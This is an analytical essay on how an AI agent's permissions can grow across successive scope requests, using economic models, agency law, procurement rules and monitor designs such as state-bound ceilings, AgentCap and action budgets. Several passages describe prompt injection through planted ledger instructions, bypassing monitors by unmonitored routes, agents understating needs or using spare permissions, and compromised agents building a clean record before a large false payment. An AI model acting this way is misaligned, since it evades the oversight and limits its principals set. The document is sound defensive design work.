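Habitual approval and forgotten grants both involve a lapse by the principal. But an agent's authority can outgrow what the principal would have accepted at the start even when the principal reads and understands every request and answers sensibly. Each answer depends on the downsides still to come, whereas the first test of erosion concerns the total, including those already incurred.

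### Three requests that each look worth granting

Suppose a finished task is worth 100 to the principal and an unfinished one is worth nothing. The agent makes three scope requests, one after another, and can't finish unless the principal grants them all. Each grant causes the principal an unrecoverable loss of 40, such as staff time or confidential data that leaves the company. The principal doesn't know how many requests will come and assumes each one is the last.

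| Request | Already lost | Result if the principal refuses | Result if the principal grants it and no more follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Second | 40 | −40 | 20 |
| Third | 80 | −80 | −20 |

At each of the three requests, the principal expects to gain 60 by granting it, because giving up another 40 would finish a task worth 100. After granting all three, the principal has given up 120 and ends with a loss of 20. A principal who foresaw all three requests would refuse the first and lose nothing.

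The principal here rightly ignores the 80 already spent, because it is gone whatever happens next. This is therefore not the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people carry on because of what they have already spent.

Knowing that more requests will follow changes the principal's decision only before the first grant. If the principal learns at the second request that a third will follow, finishing will cost another 80 and bring in 100, so continuing is still better than stopping by 20.

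A limit fixed in advance has the same problem. Suppose the principal decides at the start to accept losses of no more than 80. Granting the third request would break that limit, but the principal would end up with a loss of 80 by enforcing it and only 20 by waiving it, so a principal who is free to waive the limit will usually do so.

Late requests are also hard to refuse even when they are too broad. By the third request, the principal gains from any grant that costs less than 100. If the agent asks for control of all payments, at a cost of 95, when permission for a single reversal would be enough, the principal is still slightly better off agreeing than abandoning the job. The principal should ask for something narrower, but may not know that anything narrower would work.

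This assumes unfinished work is worthless. If the agent could hand over a partial result worth more than 60 after the second grant, the principal would do better to refuse the third. The invoice agent's reconciled accounts, with a list of exceptions, might well be worth that much. The principal loses less by refusing when the agent produces usable results as it goes.

### The soft budget constraint

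The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a similar problem in socialist economies, where state firms expected the government to cover their losses and so paid little attention to profit. Many explanations of the problem are political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows that it can also arise when a lender cares only about profit.

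In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank for one unit of capital. A good project finishes after one period. A poor project needs a second period and a second unit, and returns nothing until it is finished. The entrepreneur knows which kind of project it is, but the bank finds out only after spending the first unit. Let Π be what the bank expects to get back from a finished poor project, after the cost of monitoring it. The bank's profit is then:

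- −1 if it stops the project
- Π − 2 if it pays for the second period

The bank therefore continues whenever Π is more than 1, although the project as a whole loses money whenever Π is less than 2. If Π is 1.5, the bank loses 0.5 by continuing and 1 by stopping.

The bank's willingness to keep paying also does harm by attracting poor projects. Entrepreneurs with such projects lose out if the bank stops them halfway, so they wouldn't apply if they believed it would. But they can work out that the bank will keep paying, so they apply. A lender that also counts the entrepreneur's own benefit gives in even more readily, and a finance manager who thinks of the colleagues waiting for the accounts might do the same.

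The result assumes that the lender cannot commit in advance to refusing, which applies well to AI agents because a manager who can sign the first version of a mandate can also sign the second. It also assumes that early losses are permanent. This is true of leaked data and money paid out, but not of a permission the agent has yet to use, because the principal can still revoke it.

The analogy is weaker for the entrepreneur's secret knowledge, because at step 1 the invoice agent doesn't know that it will need payments:write and so has nothing to hide. But Dewatripont and Maskin expect similar results if the entrepreneur can shorten the project through effort that the bank can't observe. That case is closer to an agent that could have found a plan with fewer permissions but didn't look for one.

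The weakest assumption is that the party asking for more gains from finishing and fears being stopped. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they warn that a badly specified reward can also lead an agent away from what its principal intended. An agent trained mainly to finish tasks might start jobs that an agent trained to weigh their full cost would decline. The people around the agent do respond to incentives. A software vendor, for instance, may win more customers by asking for a few permissions at installation and more later than by asking for all of them at the start.

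The model also includes a remedy, which is to divide the capital between two banks. This can help because the first bank must share the return with the second, so it monitors the project less, the finished project is worth less, and continuing may no longer be profitable. A company would not get the same effect by sending later requests to a second manager who had no part in the earlier grants, because that manager would also find that spending another 40 would still return 100.

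A simpler point from the same paper applies better here. A rescue is harder to arrange when more parties have to agree to it. If payments need two approvers, fewer requests will get through, and some of those blocked will be good ones. Small banks in the paper's model similarly also deter slow projects that would have been very profitable.

### Renegotiating an incomplete contract

A mandate that doesn't mention duplicate payments resembles an incomplete contract, one that leaves out things that later turn out to matter. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their long-term contract specifies pure coal but not how much ash it may contain. Ten years later, the mine can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, and can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal. The plant has to pay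 because it has no good alternative nearby, a problem economists call hold-up.

Hart and John Moore also applied the idea to lending. A manager borrows 100 for a project that will return 120, then threatens to leave halfway through. If the project is worth nothing without the manager and the two sides have equal bargaining power, they renegotiate the debt down to 60. An investor who foresees this will not lend, just as a principal who foresaw all three requests would refuse the first. Collateral helps the investor for the same reason a usable partial result helps the principal.

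A principal can come to depend on an AI agent in the same way. By step 10, the invoice agent has gathered the invoices, the purchase order and the supplier's reply, and a replacement would have to repeat much of that work. But the invoice agent isn't making a threat to get a better deal. It asks for more because the task needs more, or because it has misjudged what the task needs.

Renegotiation can also benefit both sides. In a simplified example from Hart's lecture, a buyer values a product at 20, and the seller's cost is usually 10 but occasionally 16. A fixed price of 10 works well until the cost rises. The seller would then lose money by supplying, so the sale falls through and the two sides forgo a combined gain of 4. If they agree on a new price between 16 and 20, both profit.

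The alternative is a flexible contract, which lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16 once the cost is known. Hart and Moore's theory predicts that a seller who gets 10 under this contract will resent that the buyer could have paid more, and will do poorer work. Laboratory experiments by Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder broadly supported the theory. Buyers often chose the fixed price and earned more from it. When the researchers allowed renegotiation, the fixed price's advantage over the flexible contract grew, because trade could now go ahead at the higher cost. Sellers didn't expect a new price when their cost had not risen.

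This is encouraging for a narrow mandate that the principal amends when a real need arises. The case is weaker for AI agents. In the theory, resentment is the reason to avoid flexible contracts, and there is no good reason to expect it from software. More importantly, the buyer and seller in the experiments both saw the cost before they renegotiated, so neither could invent a need, but a finance manager often can't tell whether an agent needs what it requests.

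### Formal and real authority

When the agent knows more than the principal, the agent may in effect be making the decisions that the principal approves. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A subordinate has real authority when a manager with formal authority approves the subordinate's proposals without being able to judge them.

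In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the principal finds out, the principal picks the project. If only the subordinate finds out, the subordinate proposes a favourite, and the principal approves it for fear of choosing something worse. The principal's expected payoff is:

u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
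| B | What the principal gains from the project that suits the principal best |
| E | The probability that the principal becomes informed |
| e | The probability that the subordinate becomes informed |
| α | The share of B that the principal can expect from the subordinate's favourite |
| g_P(E) | The cost to the principal of becoming informed with probability E |

Suppose B is 100, the agent finds a workable option 90% of the time, and its favourite gives the principal 80% of the best result on average. A principal who never checks can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. Checking hard enough to be informed half the time raises this to 50 + 36 = 86, so it is worthwhile only if the effort, measured in the same units as B, is less than 14. If the finance manager would have to read a month of correspondence to judge one request, approving it unread may be the better choice.

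In Aghion and Tirole's model, principals check more when the stakes are higher, when their interests differ more from the subordinate's, and when the subordinate is less likely to be informed. They check each subordinate less when they have more subordinates, and check less when a decision is urgent. Scope requests are often urgent because work stops until someone answers. Aghion and Tirole also point out that a subordinate with a self-serving proposal might gain by delaying it until the principal has little time to investigate, although an alert principal could treat the delay as a warning.

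The argument for approving requests unread assumes that α is positive, meaning that even the subordinate's favourite option leaves the principal better off than doing nothing. That is a poor assumption for an AI agent that may be following a planted instruction. If an ordinary grant brings a gain of 60 and a harmful one a loss of 1,000, approving without checking has a positive expected value only when fewer than about 5.7% of requests are harmful. If the loss is only 100, that threshold rises to 37.5%. So the same manager could sensibly approve mail searches unread and investigate every payment.

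Aghion and Tirole consider what a principal should do when one option is harmful and the principal can't tell which. If the subordinate has evidence that the principal can easily verify, the principal should withhold approval until that evidence rules out the harmful option. For the duplicate payment, the agent could supply the two bank records for invoice 318. An explanation in the agent's own words would not be enough, because the manager can't verify it without redoing the work.

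In the model, principals also benefit from checking less, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect their proposals to prevail. Some overload in the principal's office can therefore be useful. This benefit depends on the subordinate's personal stake in the outcome, and an AI agent has no comparable stake. It is unlikely to search the mail archive less thoroughly just because a manager reads its requests. The principal of an AI agent therefore probably loses less by checking than the manager of a human team does.

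It is hard to tell from records who has real authority. One possible measure is how often the principal overrules the agent, but Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates may never propose what they expect the principal to refuse. A high approval rate could therefore mean that the agent effectively decides, or that it has adapted to the principal's wishes and rarely requests anything the principal would refuse.

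### When earlier acts pass without objection

Authority can also grow when the principal grants nothing. Under the common law of agency, people who act for someone else have authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, judging by the principal's words and conduct, including silence. Suppose a purchasing clerk may order parts worth up to €1,000 but orders €1,500 worth every month, and the manager sees and pays the invoices. After a while, the clerk may reasonably believe that such orders are allowed, and a court could agree, even if the manager had a good reason to accept each order and never intended to raise the limit.

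The doctrine applies only if the manager knew about the orders, and the clerk's belief would cover further orders of the same kind but not, for example, buying a van. The manager can also end the practice by objecting, though usually only for future orders. The manager's silence can widen what the clerk may do in future, unlike ratification in Racioppi's Mandato design.

The doctrine doesn't apply directly to an AI agent. In law, an agent is a person or an organisation that can agree to act for someone and owe them duties. Software is neither, so the law doesn't consider what the software reasonably believed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two relevant cases. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), an American court allowed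 a claim to proceed that the company supplying AI screening software, rather than the software itself, had acted as an employer's agent.

A company's silence may still have legal effects on the people its AI agent deals with. If the invoice agent has settled disputes with a supplier by email for a year and the company has honoured every settlement, the supplier can argue that it reasonably relied on the next one. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it depends on what the company's conduct led the supplier to believe, not on what the agent believed. Technical records may not resolve the argument. Blycha and colleagues note that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether that authority was validly granted.

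In practice, whether past tolerance widens an AI agent's scope depends on what enforces the limit. A program that checks each call against a signed mandate will refuse the thirteenth oversized order even if someone let twelve through by another route. A language model that reads the session's history may treat past tolerance as permission, as auto mode's classifier sometimes did. A human clerk can reasonably make that inference, but a system designer would do better to rule it out for software and require the principal to state any standing permission.

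### What it costs to refuse

A principal worried about gradual scope growth could refuse every request, but would then also lose the jobs that need only one grant. The table applies the illustration's values to two sets of ten jobs. In the first set, seven jobs need one grant, two need two and one needs three. In the second, one needs one grant, two need two and seven need three.

| Policy | Mostly short jobs | Mostly long jobs |
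|---|---|---|
| Grant every request | 440 | −40 |
| Refuse every request | 0 | 0 |
| Grant two requests, refuse the third | 380 | −460 |
| Foresee the needs and decline the three-grant jobs | 460 | 100 |

When most jobs are short, granting every request is nearly as good as perfect foresight, and the other nine jobs justify an occasional loss of 20. When most jobs are long, the principal would do better to turn down every job. In both sets, refusing the third request does worse than granting it, because the principal takes on the downside of two grants and gets nothing in return. Refusing at that point makes sense only if it changes earlier behavior, for example if the agent learns to find a plan that needs two grants, or staff stop assigning jobs that need three.

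Human subordinates can learn from a manager's reputation for refusing, but an AI agent that starts each session afresh does not, unless someone writes the policy into its instructions or its developer trains it to need less. A company that refuses the third request may therefore lose 80 repeatedly without the benefit that would justify the loss.

The principal benefits most from knowing, before the first grant, how many grants the job is likely to need. If the agent forecasts three requests at a total cost of 120, the principal can decline the job and lose nothing. Even an uncertain forecast helps, because a 10% chance of a third request is a good reason to proceed and a 70% chance may be a good reason not to.

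An agent might not forecast its needs honestly if it expects the principal to use the forecast to say no. Aghion and Tirole find that when a principal can overrule subordinates and their aims differ widely from the principal's, they share less information. An AI agent whose training rewards only finished tasks could similarly learn to understate its needs. If the agent instead lists everything it might conceivably need and the principal grants it all in advance, the agent may use the spare permissions simply because it has them, as the models in Zhang and colleagues' tests did. The principal should use the forecast to help decide whether to start, but should still grant each permission only when the agent needs it.

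A forecast can also cover needs that nobody can predict for a particular job. For example, if the company's records show that a duplicate payment turns up in one month out of ten, the agent can include that figure.

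## Can a fixed ceiling or a running total stop authority from growing?

A principal who decides one request at a time can have good reasons to waive a limit partway through a task, so several designs set the limit before the task begins. Some fix a ceiling and have a program enforce it. Others keep a running total of what the agent has received or spent, and stop when the total reaches a cap. Both approaches limit only what they count, and the principal can often raise the limit.

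### A ceiling that nothing in the session can move

Zhang and Zhang set out a formal version in July 2026, which they call state-bound authorization. It treats authority as a set of permitted effects, such as reading a file or reversing a payment. A grant fixes three things:

- a ceiling B, which contains every effect the grant can ever allow
- an initial active authority P₀, which lies inside B
- a list of the kinds of change to the agent or its task that the grant survives

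Active authority can shrink at any time. It can grow only if a condition in the grant holds, such as an invoice that cites a missing purchase order. If Qₜ is the authority proposed at time t, the active authority is:

Pₜ = Qₜ ∩ B

The operation ∩ keeps only what both sets contain. Suppose the invoice agent's ceiling includes the mail archive and reversals of up to €5,000. If the agent proposes a limit of €8,000, the formula reduces it to €5,000.

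The list of changes works separately from the ceiling. A monitor, a program outside the agent, suspends the grant after any change not on the list, even if the agent requests no new authority.

| Event | Is the change on the list? | Is the proposal inside B? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs to search the mail archive | Yes | Yes | Active, if the grant's condition holds |
| The agent proposes an €8,000 reversal limit | Yes | No | The limit stays at €5,000 |
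| The vendor replaces the underlying model | No | Yes | The monitor suspends the grant |

The last row covers a case that a ceiling alone would miss, where the new model could do only what the old one could, but the principal never agreed to let it act.

### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent or its task can produce an effect outside the ceilings that the principal has issued. Let Req(a) be the effects that action a requests, as verified by the monitor, and Eff(S, a) the effects it actually has when the system is in state S. For every action the monitor admits under a grant:

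Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The first step is an assumption that an action does nothing beyond its verified request. The second holds because the monitor admits an action only if its request fits the active authority. The third follows from the formula for Pₜ. The actual effects therefore lie inside B, and this holds for the whole session because the monitor checks every action.

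The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs, including that every protected effect passes through the monitor. If the invoice agent can reach the bank through an unmonitored command line, the ceiling doesn't limit what it pays.

The assumption about requests can fail even when the monitor works correctly. In Zhang and Zhang's counterexample, a coding agent is allowed to edit a repository and run its tests but has no tool that reaches the network. The software around the agent then loads a network service without notifying the monitor, and the test runner starts sending its output to that service. The agent's request still lists only a local test, so the monitor allows it. Each test run sends out more data, so the number of effects outside the ceiling can grow without limit.

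To stop an agent's authority from growing, the monitor has to determine everything the agent could achieve with its current tools. No program can do this exactly when the agent is allowed to run arbitrary code, so the monitor has to overestimate and will sometimes block harmless work.

The agent must also not be able to alter the monitor, its grant records or its log. An agent with permission to edit the approval policy could remove the check that the proof relies on. When the agent passes authority to a helper, the helper's share must stay within the same ceiling, as it does with the signed tokens that holders can only narrow.

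Zhang and Zhang present a formal model and do not measure how often deployed systems meet these conditions. Coding agents that can run any shell command are probably the hardest case, because a single permitted command can have many effects.

### Every new ceiling widens the bound

A principal may issue more than one grant during a job. The theorem then bounds all the effects of the job by the union of the ceilings:

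all effects ⊆ B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ

Suppose the company's first ceiling contains only invoices:read, and the finance manager issues a new ceiling at steps 4, 7 and 10. The union now contains all four permissions, the same set as the broad grant the company had avoided. Every assumption of the theorem still holds, and nobody has bypassed the monitor.

The theorem therefore rules out growth that the agent causes on its own, but not growth that the principal approves. Activation stays inside the union by construction, but each amendment the principal signs adds a term to the union.

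The union covers everything the agent could have done at any point in the job, so it never gets smaller. A ceiling that expired at step 6 still counts. This makes the union a good basis for the first test of erosion, which is whether the principal would have accepted the total at the start. Before each amendment, a system could calculate the union and show it to the finance manager along with the new request.

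### The pressure to start high

The easiest way to avoid amendments is to set a very high initial ceiling. If that ceiling covers everything, the theorem still holds but provides no protection. Zhang and Zhang note that a high ceiling weakens the guarantee and a low one interrupts useful work, but they offer no general method for choosing the ceiling.

When a ceiling is too low, an agent stops and someone complains the same day, but a ceiling that is too high causes no trouble until an attack or an error uses the excess authority. Silverlock therefore warns that policy owners may grant too much to avoid support tickets.

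Silverlock's design never adds permissions to a running task. A review process compares the permissions in a task's template with logs of earlier runs, then proposes removing unused permissions and adding ones that tasks seem to have failed without. Changes that a policy owner approves apply only to future tasks. Repeated refusals are weak evidence for adding a permission, because an attacker can keep attempting a forbidden action until it looks routine. Lack of use is also weak evidence for removing one, because the permission may be needed in a rare emergency.

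This moves amendments to the time between jobs, when the policy owner isn't under pressure to agree so that half-finished work can continue. But someone who wants the current job finished can immediately authorise a new task with a higher ceiling, and a template can still gain a permission every month. Silverlock's rule makes each increase a separate, visible decision, but it doesn't limit the number of increases.

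### Why a good record cannot raise the ceiling

Companies often give employees more authority as they prove themselves, and some guidance for AI agents recommends the same. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling, but they don't accept that a good record should raise the ceiling itself. A record of accurate work shows that an agent is competent, but a competent agent may still follow a planted instruction, and the agent may have produced much of the record itself.

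Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to €500 at first, up to €5,000 after 100 correct payments and up to €50,000 after 1,000. An agent under an attacker's influence can make 1,000 correct payments and then a false one for €50,000. If the rule requires only good conduct, the company accepted a limit of €50,000 on the first day. Zhang and Zhang prove that any such system guarantees only that the agent's authority will not exceed the highest stage it can reach through its own conduct.

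The limit can be lower if promotion requires something the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature, an outside audit or a test it can't run on itself. If the company required a signature for the last stage, the agent could reach €5,000 by itself but would need the signature to go further, whatever its payment record.

Evidence from the agent is still useful below the ceiling, where a mistake can at most activate authority the principal has already accepted. For example, a system might wait for 20 correct invoice matches before it lets the agent email suppliers. This shortens the time an unreliable agent can send email, but it doesn't stop an attacker who waits until the agent has that access.

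Active authority also tends to grow as evidence accumulates, because tests the agent has passed continue to count. Without a rule for taking authority back, the agent eventually reaches the ceiling and stays there. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any permission the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This reduces leftover authority but does not lower the bound, since the agent can earn the permission again in the same way.

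The principal may read the agent's record and sign a higher ceiling. The model only prevents the record from raising the ceiling automatically.

### Authority that follows current evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system in which authority falls when the evidence for it weakens and rises again when the evidence recovers. The principal declares a ceiling, as in the state-bound model. Below it, the system repeatedly works out how much authority is justified:

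1. It checks which pieces of evidence are still valid and apply to present conditions.
2. It derives claims from that evidence, such as that the agent trades safely in a calm market.
3. It applies the organisation's policy to those claims and sets the agent's active authority.

Checking that evidence is valid doesn't establish that it applies to the current situation. A test report on a trading agent may be genuine and recent but cover only calm markets. If prices start swinging sharply, the report no longer supports live trading, even though the agent and its credentials haven't changed. The system might then lower the agent's trading limit, require a person's approval, or restrict the agent to making recommendations.

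An approval can become outdated while an action waits in a queue. Shajari's system numbers each state of the agent's authority and marks every approval with the current number. Suppose the system approves an order under number 41. The market then becomes volatile, so the system lowers the trading limit and moves to number 42. The component that protects the market connection rejects the order when it arrives because its number is outdated, and the agent has to request authorisation again. Increasing the agent's authority also changes the number, so it can force the system to repeat some approvals too.

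In the state-bound model, a change that is not on the list suspends the whole grant until someone intervenes. By contrast, Shajari's system can reduce one part of an agent's authority and later restore it automatically, which would suit long jobs in which conditions change often. Restoring authority this way is an activation, because the principal's ceiling does not change.

Shajari tested the system with scripted trading scenarios and a simulated broker. The system reduced and restored authority as intended and rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. These tests show that the software follows its rules in one domain, but not that the rules prevent harmful trades, and Shajari does not claim that they do. The result also depends on who supplies the evidence. If the agent writes the reports that justify its trading limit, Zhang and Zhang's argument applies, and the only dependable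 limit is the ceiling.

### When two permissions do more than each alone

A ceiling that lists permitted effects can fail to account for their combined result. An invoice agent with both mail:read and mail:send can disclose the archive, which neither permission allows alone. Every check in the proof still succeeds, because reading and sending are each within B. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this limit and say that confidentiality requires controls on information flow.

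In Silverlock's design, certain events remove permissions for the rest of the task. For example, the policy classes a payment processor's report as protected. When the nightly reconciliation agent collects that report, the system closes the routes to the processor and the support service before releasing the report to the agent. The agent next reads a ledger containing a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this but is refused, because the system had removed that permission before the agent saw any protected data.

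The agent can still post its result to the finance team's channel, but only as a status and some totals in a fixed format with no free text. The invoice agent has to contact a supplier after reading the archive, so a complete ban on sending after reading would stop its job. It could instead send a similar fixed form containing only an invoice number, two amounts and a standard question, which would greatly reduce what it could leak. The supplier's address would have to come from the approved list, not from a message in the archive.

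### AgentCap's budgets and forbidden combinations

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system, AgentCap, in which a policy can forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together. The system sits between the agent and its tools. For each call, the agent must obtain a signed token that names the action, the resource and the declared purpose. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one transfer.

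AgentCap issues a token only after several checks. The policy must allow the token's purpose, and a trusted source must support sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment. The agent must already hold any permission the policy requires first. The new token must also not complete a forbidden combination with other tokens the agent holds in the same session.

Before anyone deploys a policy, a separate program looks for combinations of permissions that the author forgot to forbid. It checked all 28 pairs in a customer-service policy with eight permissions. The policy forbade six pairs, and the program found that none of the others joined sensitive data to an outside channel. It also found that the agent could never delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. Without this check, the agent might be refused in the middle of a job for no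 clear reason, and someone might respond by granting it far too much authority.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two OpenAI models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
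| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

On tasks without attacks, completion fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some calls failed because the agent lacked a required permission or a detail had no trusted source. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o either aimed only to change the text of its answer or used details that the policy failed to protect.

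These are good results, but they come from all the checks together, so they don't show how much the forbidden combinations contributed. In a small separate test, AgentCap blocked both forbidden combinations that the researchers tried. The researchers also wrote each AgentDojo policy from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and fixed it before the tests began. But a company whose agent meets an unforeseen need would have a less complete policy.

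A call budget alone offers much less protection. In another controlled scenario, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a version that limited only the lifetime and the number of calls allowed eight calls before its budget ran out. The budget also covers only one token. AgentCap's policy language cannot limit how many tokens an agent receives in a session, so an agent that passes the checks each time could make one transfer per token for as long as the session lasts. To cap the total, the company would have to count transfers across tokens.

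The rule on combinations has a similar gap, because it covers only permissions the agent holds at the same time. If the token for reading mail expires before the agent requests one for sending, the agent never holds both, but it still has the messages in its working context. AgentCap's check on sensitive details may catch some of these leaks. Silverlock's rule addresses the problem more directly, because it depends on whether the agent has read protected data.

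Some dangers arise only when an agent holds three permissions together. Suppose an agent can read payroll records, write to an internal folder and change who may open that folder. Any two of these permissions are fairly safe, but all three let the agent publish the payroll. AgentCap turns a rule against combining three groups of permissions into rules against each pair of groups, so the company would have to forbid pairs that do no harm. The number of combinations to consider also grows quickly, since eleven permissions form 55 pairs but 165 sets of three.

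### A price for every action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, adapts an idea from insurance. Each risky action has a price, and the agent works from a budget that falls with every action the system allows. The agent never holds the credentials for a database or payment service. It can only propose actions, which then go through three stages:

1. **Quote.** The system identifies the action and a safer substitute, such as a draft for a person to approve. It then makes a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than the substitute. That estimate is the price.
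2. **Bind.** If the price fits the remaining budget, the system deducts it and issues a token for that action. Otherwise it uses the substitute or refers the matter to a person.
3. **Commit.** The tool accepts the token only if the action, the rules and the relevant data are the same as they were at the quote.

If K₀ is the starting budget and c₁, c₂ and so on are the prices of the actions already allowed, the budget left is:

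K = K₀ − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Suppose the company sets a budget of 1,000 and the system counts each reversal of a large payment as 300 against it. After the system allows three reversals, only 100 is left, so it turns the fourth into a draft for the finance manager. The budget stops the fourth because of the three before it, even if each looks reasonable alone.

When an action turns out well, the system doesn't return the money set aside for it. So an agent that has done nothing wrong will eventually run out of money, and someone has to decide whether to give it more. That decision is an amendment, and the cap works only if the principal doesn't refill the budget automatically.

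Chen's system is meant to stop an agent from getting around its budget by splitting an action into parts. For example, it should recognise five small refunds as one large refund and charge them to the same budget. Two agents that share a budget can't both spend what remains, because the system deducts each amount in a single operation.

The system doesn't limit the total of small, unrelated payments. It treats any payment below a fixed amount as approved in advance and doesn't count it against the budget. If that amount is €100, a thousand unrelated refunds of €50 would total €50,000 and use none of the budget. A company worried about authority growing slowly would want a second counter for these payments.

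Chen also derives a guarantee about losses. Suppose the probability that each price is too low is at most αᵢ, and these limits add up to no more than α. Then total losses stay within the total set aside throughout the job with a probability of at least 1 − α. If α is divided equally among 100 actions, a 95% guarantee requires each price to be high enough 99.95% of the time. Estimating such rare losses accurately is difficult, and Chen leaves a direct test of this condition to later work.

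Chen compared a database, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks, and found that the budget needed to release half of the agents' risky actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference. A company therefore can't take a budget that suits one kind of work and use it for another. In a live database test, none of the three models working under the same rules caused a loss when the budget was low. After a refusal, though, they differed in how many more actions they proposed that would count against the budget, so a persistent agent may need a larger budget, or more supervision, for the same task.

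The system also leaves the problem of combined permissions mostly unsolved. Reading has its own budget, and Chen does not aim for the design to protect fully against data leaks. The budget deduction for an email would have to reflect what the agent had read before writing it, which is much harder to estimate than the size of a refund.

### How procurement law counts changes

Public authorities have long faced a similar problem with contractors. An authority may run a fair competition for a small contract and then enlarge it, one change at a time, into a contract that other firms would have competed for. Article 72 of Directive 2014/24, which the EU (2014) adopted, sets out when an authority may change a contract without holding a new competition. Its main grounds treat the size of a change differently:

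| Ground for the change | Limit on value | How the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| The original documents provide for it in a clear review clause | None | The clause must state the scope, nature and conditions of the change |
| Extra work is necessary and changing contractor is impractical | 50% of the original value | To each change separately |
| A careful authority could not have foreseen the need | 50% of the original value | To each change separately |
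| The change is small | Below the EU threshold, and below 10% of the initial value for services and supplies or 15% for works | To the net total of all changes |
| The change is not substantial | None | The authority compares the changed contract with the original |

A review clause works like a ceiling with activation, because the authority decides in advance what may change and when. The other grounds are closer to amendments.

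Take a service contract worth €1,000,000. The limit for small changes is €100,000, because 10% of the value is less than the threshold of €140,000 that Il Sole 24 Ore gives for supplies and services. Suppose the authority adds work worth €40,000 three times:

| Change | Size of this change | Net total | Allowed as a small change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | €40,000 (4%) | Yes |
| Second | 4% | €80,000 (8%) | Yes |
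| Third | 4% | €120,000 (12%) | No |

If the 10% limit applied to each change separately, all three would pass, and 25 changes of this size would double the contract price.

The 50% limit applies to each change separately. Three unforeseeable events could each justify an increase of €500,000, raising the price from €1,000,000 to €2,500,000 without breaking the limit. The directive sets no maximum for the total in such cases. Instead, the authority must publish a notice of each change, keep the overall nature of the contract the same, and not use a series of changes to get around the law.

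The directive's definition of a substantial change is very close to the first test of erosion. A change is substantial if including it in the original competition would have let in other candidates or led the authority to accept a different offer. Changes are compared with the original contract, so earlier changes don't become the new starting point.

Authorities have used these rules for years, and disputes about them have reached the EU's highest court. DeBandt's *Clarifications from the CJEU about the notion "modification of contracts during their term"* describes an Austrian case in which an authority cancelled part of an electrical contract for a school campus after a fire. The authorities' years of use show that organisations can apply a cumulative limit, but not that the limit keeps costs down.

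On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* reports that the proposal would treat changes of up to 15% of the initial value as not substantial, and would require authorities to publish changes above 50% in advance. It also reports that official evaluations found the 2014 rules too rigid and a source of legal uncertainty. Any company that writes similar rules for its agents should expect similar complaints.

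### A running total for an agent's mandate

The procurement rule is easy to apply to monetary limits. Suppose the invoice agent's first mandate allows reversals of up to €5,000, and the finance manager raises the limit four times by the largest amount the rule permits.

| Rule for each increase | Limit after four increases |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% of the current limit | €25,313 |
| Up to 50% of the original limit | €15,000 |
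| All increases together below 10% of the original limit | Less than €5,500 |

Only the last rule holds no matter how many times the manager signs. A mandate should also keep a record of its first version, because a system that knows only the current limit can't apply either of the other two rules.

Permissions are harder to add up. Percentages don't work, because when a mandate starts with one permission, almost any addition is a large increase. The company could instead give each permission a weight and set a fixed cap on the sum. The table uses Parkinson and colleagues' weights of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and adds an illustrative surcharge of 3 once the agent has been able both to read and to send mail.

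| Step | Permission added | Running total | Total with the surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoices:read | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | mail:read | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | mail:send | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | payments:write | 8 | 11 |

With a cap of 6, the simple total allows the first three permissions and stops the job for a full review at step 10. The surcharge moves the review up to step 7, when the agent can first send out what it has read. The weights are rough guesses, but a company can discuss and correct them before the job begins, when nobody is waiting for the accounts.

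This total should still count withdrawn scopes, whereas the procurement rule uses a net total. If the manager withdraws mail:read at step 7, its weight should stay in the total until a new session starts without the messages the agent has read.

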